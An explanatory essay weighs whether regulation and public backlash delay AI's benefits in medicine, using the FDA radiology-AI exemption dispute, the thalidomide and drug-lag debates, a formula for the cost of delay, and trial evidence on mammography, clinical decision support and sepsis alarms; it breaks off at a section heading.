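# Could regulation and public backlash slow AI's benefits in science, education and medicine? The arguments and the trade-off with preventing misuse

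## The argument and its premises

Doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, chemists use it to look for drugs, and pupils use it as a tutor. Governments are writing rules for it, and part of the public opposes it. Some people argue that strict rules or public hostility will delay benefits in science, education and medicine, and that the delay itself does harm. Others argue that rules are needed to prevent misuse, and that without them AI would bring smaller benefits or lose public consent. Much of the dispute is about opportunity cost, which here means the benefits lost when someone blocks or delays a use of AI.

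### A scan reader, held and released

Some software marks suspected cancers or bleeding on medical images. To sell it in the United States, a maker usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the "510(k)" route, by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that sells such software in more than 40 countries, asked the FDA for a partial exemption. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the exemption would have let a maker with one earlier clearance skip the 510(k) for further products of certain types and monitor them after sale instead. In *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company argued that delays and costs keep American patients from getting tools already available in Europe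 and the Asia-Pacific region.

Suppose software for detecting nodules on medical scans works well. While regulators review it, a radiologist misses a nodule that the software would have marked, and the patient starts treatment months late.

Now suppose that the same program misses nodules on images from one brand of scanner, and that nobody checks before it goes on sale. The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), warned the FDA that such failures may go unnoticed, because a missed finding does not look like a malfunction. The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, partly because users may not catch such errors, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. On a screening mammogram, for example, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

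The agency also disclosed that, for one type of scan software, it had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years. It did so each time partly because of weaknesses in performance testing, and many of the makers already had a clearance. Both sides can use this figure, since each hold delayed a product and may have stopped a faulty one. But the FDA counted poor test methods together with poor test results, so we can't tell from it how many of the programs would have misread scans.

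Faults also get past review. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 cleared AI devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices that lacked a clinical performance study, against 2.6% of those that had one. Every device in both studies had passed review, so the figures do not show what would happen without it, and a recall does not prove that a patient was harmed. Standalone software, the category nearest to a scan reader, also had a much lower recall rate (2.1%) than software built into hardware (12.1%).

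### The case against a rule

Set out in full, the case against a strict rule runs:

1. AI would soon bring large benefits in a given field.
2. The rule, or a public backlash, would prevent or delay them.
3. The loss is greater than the harm averted.

If all three hold, the rule is worse than no rule and lawmakers should reject it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes roughly this argument against broad US state laws on AI. The benefits it lists include faster drug development, better diagnosis and tailored tutoring, and it counts projects that never start as losses.

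Any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true. It is easy to accept the first too quickly. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, most AI devices on the American market have no prospective study of whether patients do better with them. Delaying one of these devices might deprive patients of a large benefit or of none.

Even when premises 1 to 3 are all true, they count only against the rule in question. Rejecting all regulation takes a further premise:

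4. No other rule would avert the harm at a smaller loss.

A case against all regulation must also rule out lighter rules. Suppose a strict rule prevents 100 units of harm but also prevents 150 units of benefit, leaving people worse off than with no rule. A lighter rule that prevents 50 units of harm and 15 units of benefit would still leave them 35 units better off than no rule. Opponents of any regulation must therefore show that every rule anyone could reasonably write would prevent more benefit than harm, which is a much stronger claim than saying the strict rule would.

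In the radiology dispute, hardly anyone made that claim. Harrison.ai itself asked for a different rule, under which exempted products would still have been subject to audits, adverse event reports and recalls. The FDA pointed makers to "predetermined change control plans", under which it approves a set of future updates in advance. RSNA opposed the exemption but conceded that the present system, which often locks a program after clearance, may increase clinical risk. It wanted the change plans to be compulsory and both hospitals and vendors to report faults. The American College of Radiology (2026) listed conditions for any exemption the FDA might grant, including a public summary of each device and compulsory participation in a national performance registry.

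Each of these parties had an interest in the outcome. Harrison.ai had eight clearances and would have qualified for the exemption, while a newcomer with none would not. The American College of Radiology runs the kind of registry it wanted to make compulsory, and its members feared unpaid work checking products that the FDA no longer reviewed. Small practices might not have been able to do those checks at all.

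### From one rule to all rules

People nonetheless go from "this rule is too burdensome" to "regulation is too burdensome". The step is hard to notice because "regulation" can mean either a single rule or the whole activity of making and enforcing rules. Legislatures also tend to vote on one bill at a time, so the choice appears to be that bill or nothing, and a less burdensome rule that nobody drafted is left out of the comparison.

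People who make the sweeping version of the argument often mean something narrower. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy scholar and a leading advocate of light regulation, observed in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that people on his side rarely call for abolishing any law or agency. Most mean something like "don't rush to regulate". The Cato Institute likewise grants that not all regulation halts innovation, and it recommends supervised trials of new products.

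A more serious argument for the general conclusion starts from distrust of rule-making itself. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies the regulation of new technologies, describes politicians under pressure to be seen acting before they know what the danger is. Howell's example is the early rule that a man with a flag must walk in front of a motor car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. If lawmakers usually misjudge new technology like this, premise 4 gains general support. But showing that they usually do would require the record of many rules, and this example is only one.

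### The case for a rule against misuse

The argument on the other side has the same form:

1. Without a rule, people would soon use AI to do serious harm in a given field.
2. The rule would prevent or reduce that harm.
3. The harm averted is greater than the benefit lost.

It follows that this rule is better than none. To show that it is also the right rule, its supporters need a fourth premise of their own, that no other rule would prevent as much harm with a smaller loss. They too skip a step when they argue from "criminals are using AI" to "so pass this bill" without asking whether criminals would obey it.

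Both camps estimate the same quantities: the size of the benefits, how much the rule would delay them, the harm expected without the rule, and the share of that harm the rule would prevent. The third premise is the same on both lists, except that the inequality is reversed.

Several writers deny that benefit and protection necessarily conflict. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, hold that thoughtful regulation is the foundation of innovation because it gives firms legal certainty and consumers a reason to trust them. If they are right, premise 2 of the case against regulation fails for rules of that kind. Herbosch (2026) also rejects a necessary trade-off, but disputes premise 4 instead, proposing narrow duties of documentation and accountability in place of both sweeping ethical mandates and inaction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce,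 a business lobby, partly agrees. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. All three sources state positions without measuring how often actual rules protect people with little loss of benefit.

### Regulation, backlash, misuse and bias

Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces. Backlash is organised or widespread public opposition, expressed through votes, boycotts, protests, refusal to use AI, or pressure for bans. Backlash can deter uses of AI that the law allows. Repealing a ban can therefore bring back a tutoring program that a school dropped because of the ban, but not one it dropped because parents objected. Backlash can also lead to regulation when angry voters ask for laws, and a scandal in an unregulated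 market can cause backlash.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, as in fraud, sexual deepfakes, disinformation or cyberattacks. Bias means systematically worse results for some groups of people, with or without ill intent. For example, an AI scan reader trained mostly on one population may miss more cancers in another, even while it improves care overall. The scanner fault imagined earlier would be an ordinary defect rather than misuse, and it would count as bias only if it mainly affected some group. These differences matter for premise 2 of the case for rules. Testing before sale can find defects and bias, which is why RSNA asked for results by patient subgroup, but it does much less to prevent misuse.

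### Two errors and two defaults

A regulator can wrongly block a product that would do good, or wrongly allow one that does harm. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, treats the choice as a problem in signal detection, the mathematics of deciding on imperfect evidence. In the simplest case the evidence cannot tell harmful products from harmless ones at all. Let *p* be the chance that a product is harmful, *A* the cost of wrongly allowing it and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Allowing then has an expected cost of *pA*, and blocking one of (1 − *p*)*B*, so the regulator should block when

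(1 − *p*)*B* < *pA*.

If a product has a 10% chance of being harmful and *B* is 1, the better choice depends on *A*. If *A* is 20, the average loss is 2 from allowing the product and 0.9 from blocking it, so blocking is better. If *A* is 5, the average loss from allowing it falls to 0.5, so allowing is better. People who agree about the odds can therefore disagree about the decision because they disagree about the size of the losses. When tests do provide some information, Kaivanto finds a middle range of ratios between the two losses in which the best policy is to wait and monitor.

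Kaivanto also stresses that the harm from a mistaken intervention depends on which intervention it is, so one must name the candidate rules before weighing them. This restates premise 4 from the regulator's point of view.

Often nobody can estimate these costs well, and the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The precautionary principle is the view that society should hold back a technology with possible serious harms until someone shows it to be acceptably safe. Kaivanto sets out several versions, which differ in strength. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and does not mention costs. The strictest version forbids an activity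 until there is scientific proof that the damage will not occur, a standard that hardly any medicine could meet.

Thierer defines permissionless innovation, the opposite default, as allowing experiments with new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and dealing with problems as they develop. He wants policy to rest on evidence of concrete harm rather than worst-case hypotheticals, but admits that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, object that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as little better than Luddism to advance a free-market agenda.

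The moderate forms of the two views are closer than the debate suggests. Kaivanto argues that a weak precautionary principle is compatible with a weak "innovation principle", an idea from European industry that lawmakers should assess how each proposal affects innovation. Both require lawmakers to count the harms of regulating too little and of regulating too much. The strong forms conflict because each treats one kind of loss as too serious for any gain elsewhere to outweigh.

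### Rules on uses and rules on models

A use-based rule covers what people use an AI system for, such as diagnosis or grading. FDA clearance works this way. The agency would not treat software that detects a suspicious spot as interchangeable with software that scores how suspicious the spot is, because each task needs its own tests. A model-based rule applies to the AI model itself, however people use it, and usually only above some level of computing power or capability. It typically targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

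The Cato Institute regards rules on models as the greatest threat to AI's development and spread, because they burden every use of a model at once. The argument for such rules starts from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Howell, who is skeptical of early regulation, points out that the people a medicine might harm are fairly obviously those who take it, while the developers of an openly released model do not necessarily control who uses it later. A ban on fraudulent uses would still apply to those users, but for some dangers, rules may be able to control the technology only before its release.

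Premise 3 is hardest to settle for rules of this kind. In a September 2025 revision, Kaivanto concluded that the harm from the two errors can't be credibly estimated because such models are general-purpose. That weakens confident claims either way about whether a model-based rule's benefits outweigh its harms.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better estimates also has a drawback, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is still easy to change, its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are visible, the technology has become hard to change. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

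*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives an example of each half. The first is the European Union's 2021 draft of its AI Act, which ran to over 100 pages but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". (Legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024.) The second is nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The industry settled on light water reactors, which even then did not look like the most promising design for efficiency or safety. The rule helped to lock in that technology, so regulating early can create the rigidity it was meant to prevent.

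Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that lawmakers should rely mostly on liability after harm occurs, and restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. Liability is little use, however, against a harm that no payment can undo. For such cases they cite theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which society keeps AI out of high-risk sectors until experience in safer ones has shown the danger to be small. Eguiluz and Laukyte think the EU's Act avoids the dilemma by matching duties to levels of risk. Collingridge himself advised moving in small steps and keeping designs flexible, so that mistakes stay easy to correct. The FDA's change control plans take a similar approach to programs that read medical scans, letting makers alter them after doctors have come to depend on them. But RSNA complained that the plans are voluntary and that makers use them inconsistently.

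## What a delay costs and how to count it

The dispute over AI scan readers resembles one that economists and the FDA had over medicines half a century ago. Critics of strict drug rules argued that patients die from waiting for good drugs as well as from taking bad ones. People who want AI to reach hospitals faster now make the same argument, and some repeat an old arithmetic mistake.

### Thalidomide

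Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected its application within 60 days. The company had to submit evidence that the drug was safe, but not that it worked, and hardly anyone supervised the tests on patients.

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in West Germany in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Sellers in 46 countries advertised it as completely safe until it left the market in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The drug caused malformations in at least 10,000 children, about half of them West German, and many more deaths before birth, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

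In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the safety data were too weak. Even so, the company seeking approval had already given more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). The FDA's official history, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, reports 17 affected births in the country. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Gieringer estimates that approval might have added 10,000 to 19,000.

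This is the classic case for review before sale, but Kelsey's refusal may have protected Americans mainly by delaying the drug. Gieringer points out that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the birth defects, so further laboratory tests might well have missed them. Americans learned of the danger because Europeans had taken the drug first, a warning no country would have had if all of them had waited.

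Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled clinical studies that a drug worked, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

The FDA's approvals of innovative drugs then fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. In 1973 Sam Peltzman, a Chicago-school economist, tried to work out whether consumers had gained or lost from the amendments.

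Peltzman reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been prescribing ineffective drugs by mistake, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they found out. As Seidman describes the study, Peltzman compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that ineffective drugs had wasted little money and that the 1962 amendments saved consumers only about $100 million a year. He estimated that the amendments also cost consumers $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition kept prices up. That left a net loss of $250–350 million a year. Peltzman could only speculate about safety, but he thought Americans would probably do better to accept a higher risk of another thalidomide for faster advances.

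Critics called the delay the "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell documented it drug by drug, comparing the United States with Britain. His *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) covered nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973.

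The economist Milton Friedman blamed regulators' slowness on their incentives, in remarks quoted by Econlib, an economics website. He argued that an official who rejects a drug that might have saved millions of lives suffers nothing, because nobody will ever know who those people were, while one who approves another thalidomide will lose their job. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had held too many hearings on bad approvals to count, and that the agency could not find one about a failure to approve. A former FDA reviewer, writing for the Hoover Institution, recalls a supervisor who agreed that a drug was safe and effective but would not sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

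Seidman accepts that politicians favor visible victims, but adds that this can also lead to too little protection. Society will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner and comparatively little on making mines safer. The harm from faulty diagnostic software may be more like the harm from unsafe mines than the harm from thalidomide, since a patient whose tumor the software misses may never learn that it was to blame. Friedman's argument is weaker for diagnostic software than for drugs, because the victims of faulty software and the victims of delay may both be invisible.

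### The replies to Peltzman

A Senate subcommittee under Gaylord Nelson held hearings in 1973, largely to rebut Peltzman. The FDA testified that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that important new drugs had appeared at a steady rate for 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline in his model. He later answered that the FDA's choice of "important" drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list did show a significant shift. Nelson objected to using sales as a measure of medical worth, citing a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought it should rarely be used. Gieringer, who shares Peltzman's view that the rules did more harm than good, concedes this point because worthless patent medicines had also sold well.

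The objection about causes weakened Peltzman's estimate more. He attributed the whole slowdown to regulation, but new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, and some American companies may have grown more cautious after thalidomide regardless of the law. A later study by the economist Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, still found that regulation had cut the introduction of new drugs by 60%. The rules therefore likely did slow new drugs, though Peltzman probably overstated the effect.

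In 1973 the FDA told the subcommittee that Americans were not missing any important drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, since the FDA decides which drugs count as known to be safe and effective. The next year the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the claim and said that any drug lag was the inevitable result of the law's standards, though he opposed repealing them. An economist on the staff of a government review panel concluded that the evidence was not enough to judge firmly whether consumers had gained or lost overall.

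Gieringer tried to count lives instead of dollars, reasoning that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a year's delay results in 1,000 more deaths. The estimates of how far new drugs had lowered death rates from stroke, tuberculosis and other diseases came partly from experts' guesses. By this method, approval delays of 8 to 19 months led to 21,000 to 120,000 more deaths a decade, while strict review prevented 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries.

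Gieringer admits that this may overstate the loss, because an approved drug may not be widely used. Doctors made little use of drugs for high blood pressure for more than a decade after the first approvals, until a public campaign promoted treatment. Wardell's estimate that the heart drug practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year likewise assumed that doctors "used [it] optimally", which is unlikely for any drug. Practolol also led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, and its side effects became known only after 250,000 patient-years of use.

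### The 795,000 figure

The argument now appears in debates about AI. In September 2026, some technology executives called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, replied that they had ignored what happens to patients in the meantime. The article cites a Johns Hopkins University estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this "the baseline a slowdown would protect". Newton's company, which the article discloses, assembles patients' medical histories from different providers and could gain from faster adoption of health software.

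The estimate comes from Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. For stroke, 952,000 cases a year and an error rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 errors and, by their estimate, 94,000 serious harms. They then extrapolated to all diseases and estimated 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities, with a plausible range for the total of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The case numbers date from 2012–14.

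Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) examined the estimate's weak points in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal. The share of errors that lead to serious harm comes from only five studies, which together recorded 374 such harms. Two of the studies asked doctors to recall errors, and people tend to recall the worst ones. The data also don't show what would have happened to the same patients with a correct diagnosis, so they prefer to say that errors "contributed to" the harm. They think a more conservative calculation by Newman-Toker's team, 549,000 serious harms a year, is probably nearer the truth.

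That is still an enormous number of people, but no one knows how much of the problem AI could remove. Newman-Toker and colleagues call preventability "uncertain". They suggest that halving errors in the 15 diseases might prevent about 200,000 serious harms a year, but they don't say that any tool can do so. Some errors also have causes that a better scan reader wouldn't fix, such as Newton's own example of a patient record stuck in another hospital's computer system. The study also left out false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so it can't show whether a tool that catches more disease also harms more healthy people.

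### From the baseline to the loss

To get from a baseline to the cost of a delay, one has to multiply by several fractions and then subtract. Let *N* be the number of deaths a year from some cause, *r* the share of them that the tool prevents where doctors use it, *a* the share of places that would have adopted it during the delay, *t* the length of the delay in years, and *H* the deaths that review prevents by catching faults. Then

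net loss = (*N* × *r* × *a* × *t*) − *H*.

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a tool would prevent 10% of those deaths. If a fifth of hospitals would have adopted the tool during a one-year delay, then before subtracting *H* the delay results in 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = 200 additional deaths. The baseline of 10,000 would be the right figure only if the tool prevented every death and every hospital adopted it at once.

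With the same invented percentages, a year's delay would lead to about 16,000 additional deaths and disabilities using the 795,000 figure, and about 11,000 using the lower one. These losses would be serious, and a lawmaker should want a good reason to accept them. But the result depends heavily on *r*, which is usually a guess. Few good studies show what prevents diagnostic errors, according to Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues. Newton cites large studies of AI for sepsis and breast screening, which are the right kind of evidence for *r*, but only for those two uses.

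The formula counts only what patients lose during the delay, but a late start can keep causing deaths after the delay ends. Suppose that, without the delay, another fifth of hospitals would have adopted the tool each year until all of them had it. If the delay pushes that schedule back by a year, adoption runs 20 percentage points behind for five years, and the total loss is 1,000 lives rather than 200. If hospitals catch up as soon as the tool goes on sale, the loss stays at 200. Gieringer's method assumes that they never catch up.

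A large enough *H* can turn the delay's net loss into a net gain. In the example, the net loss falls to 150 lives if review catches faults that would kill 50 people, and the delay saves a net 100 lives if review catches faults that would kill 300. *H* should include only faults that review would find, and testing can miss a terrible one, as it did with thalidomide. People may also turn to something worse while they wait. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that studies of the FDA are incomplete unless they count the unapproved and possibly unsafe treatments that patients use before an approved one arrives. Mulligan also finds that fast vaccine approval in 2020, when *N* was huge and adoption was quick, had unprecedented net benefits.

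The loss also depends on what the rule delays. Newton notes that the FDA has already authorized more than 1,500 AI devices and asks anyone who wants to slow only frontier models to write an exemption for medicine. With such an exemption, hospitals would keep their stroke detectors, and the loss would be whatever medical gains the delayed models would have brought.

### Harm or lost benefit

People who agree on all these numbers may still weigh them differently. The Cato Institute says that holding back AI "can itself cause harm". Others reply that delaying a cure only fails to benefit patients, and that injuring someone is worse.

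The best argument for calling delay a harm is that a ban is an action. A patient wants a treatment, a company is willing to sell it, and the state threatens to punish the company if it does. If a gunman stops a surgeon mid-operation and the patient dies, we blame the gunman, even though the patient was already ill. On this view, a regulator who blocks a working treatment is in a similar position, however good the motive.

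The opposing view is that the disease, rather than the delay, kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to an invention that someone else might make. Someone who forces a brilliant chemist to retire wrongs the chemist, but we would not say that this person killed everyone the chemist's next drug might have cured. A patient injured by faulty software had a right not to be injured, and may not have known that anyone was taking a risk with their health. On this view, calling a delay "harm" wrongly treats it as being as blameworthy as an injury.

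The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it does not clearly favor regulators. A regulator who lets a bad product through has also only failed to prevent an injury, since the maker caused it, while blocking a good product requires the active use of force. Supporters of review can answer that the state has a stronger duty to protect people from being injured by others than to speed up cures.

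Some people reject the distinction for public policy. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's subcommittee that the only choice was between one set of deaths and illnesses and another. Anyone who keeps the distinction has to say how much it matters. In the example, a year's delay results in 200 deaths and review prevents 50, so the delay is justified only if a death from a faulty product counts for more than four deaths from a late one.

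Which comparison fits better depends on how close a treatment is to reaching patients. Holding back a scan reader that has already worked well in trials is fairly close to stopping the surgeon. Limiting the training of new frontier models is closer to retiring the chemist, because nobody yet knows which cures, if any, those models would help find.

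## Medicine: what AI offers and which rules hold it back

The strongest evidence that AI helps doctors find disease comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI changes doctors' reasoning. Both uses have been tested in randomized trials, which assign people to groups by chance. The evidence for most medical AI is much weaker, including for one sepsis alarm that people often cite as proof that AI saves lives.

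### Mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The software sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

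*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it. They also did 44% less reading, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers does not prove that women live longer, because some tumors would never have caused harm. A stricter measure is the number of interval cancers, which are those that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the drop may be due to chance. The trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

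The same paper gives a more impressive figure. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain. One can roughly reproduce both numbers from the rates above:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%.

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, and little from the 0.2 fewer missed. Any harmless tumors among the extra cancers would also raise sensitivity. The European panel thinks most were dangerous, since they were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round would be a good test, because if AI found dangerous tumors earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in those women next time.

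Newton uses MASAI to argue against a slowdown in the United States. AI may well increase detection there too, but it would save less labor, because American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

The final result appeared in January 2026, three years after the last woman enrolled. Researchers spent two of those years waiting for interval cancers to appear. A regulator who insisted on the final result would have kept the software out of clinics until then. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found no drop in detection and the same false-positive rate, 1.5%, in both groups. A regulator who wanted both speed and evidence could have allowed the software after that analysis and withdrawn it if the final result was bad.

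### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. Penda built a program called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) at each stage of a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one is an alert the officer must read before going on.

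*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the program. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits that used the program. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers worked for Penda and for OpenAI, which makes the model.

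A randomized trial followed in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients and only 9% of the control patients. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the program was safe and that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

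Yet officers with AI gave better care, with 1.7 times the odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan. Their patients may not have done measurably better because about 98% of patients in both groups recovered without a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

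Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and rejected it in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the alerts unjustified.

The two studies show why a fall in errors is a poor guide to deaths prevented, the *r* in the formula for the harm from a delay. But even a modest benefit may be worth having, because the model cost four US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the results may not carry over to richer countries, where care is already better, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

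### Chatbots and note-takers

Other 2026 studies of language models mostly measured outcomes other than health. In Brodeur (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, in the days before an urgent care appointment. They were highly satisfied, but the study had no comparison group. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions built to prepare people for a doctor's visit. Users of the special versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, but they reported this right after the chat, so the study doesn't show whether their visits went better.

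AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, have spread furthest. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarizes a study that compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking. Both improved some measures of burnout, but the time savings were mixed and both made clinically significant mistakes. Hospitals' own figures are more favorable. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists one hospital system that claimed an 83% cut in the effort of writing notes.

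### Two sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill within days if treatment starts late. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran a sepsis alarm in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. In 2022 they reported that sepsis deaths were 18.7% lower among flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Newton presents this as the clearest example of what a slowdown would put at risk.

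The figure compares two groups of patients who all had an alert, those whose clinicians responded quickly and those whose clinicians did not. It does not compare hospitals with and without the alarm, and patients were not randomly assigned to a quick response.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the alarm has no effect on deaths and that two wards each have 100 flagged patients. In the well-staffed ward, staff confirm 80 alerts quickly, and 10% of patients die whether or not their alerts were confirmed quickly. In the short-staffed ward, staff confirm 40 quickly, and 15% of patients die, again regardless of confirmation. Across both wards, 14 of the 120 patients with quick confirmation die (11.7%), compared with 11 of the other 80 (13.8%), so quick confirmation appears to cut the death rate by 15%.

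The Hopkins researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but records rarely capture how ill a patient looked or how busy the shift was. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, therefore rated the study at serious risk of bias. The bias could also make the alarm look less effective than it is, if clinicians hurry to the patients who look sickest, because those patients are more likely to die anyway.

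Stanford HAI lists the 18.7% reduction among the results of a 2025 rollout at 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals, but it links to the 2022 Hopkins paper, so the listing doesn't independently confirm the figure. Better support comes from the University of California San Diego, where researchers found a 17% reduction in sepsis deaths after a different alarm went live. They adjusted for changes in the mix of patients and for existing trends, but because the study compared deaths before and after the change, some other improvement could still explain the reduction.

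Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model at their hospital. It had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Supporters of prior review can point to this case because the model was already in wide use before independent researchers showed how badly it could perform.

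Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it beat the first version at all four. However, with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites, so a setting that suits one hospital may fail at another. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model saves lives.

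In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, even though the better one had come out three years earlier and no regulator was keeping them from upgrading.

### Getting a tool to patients in the United States

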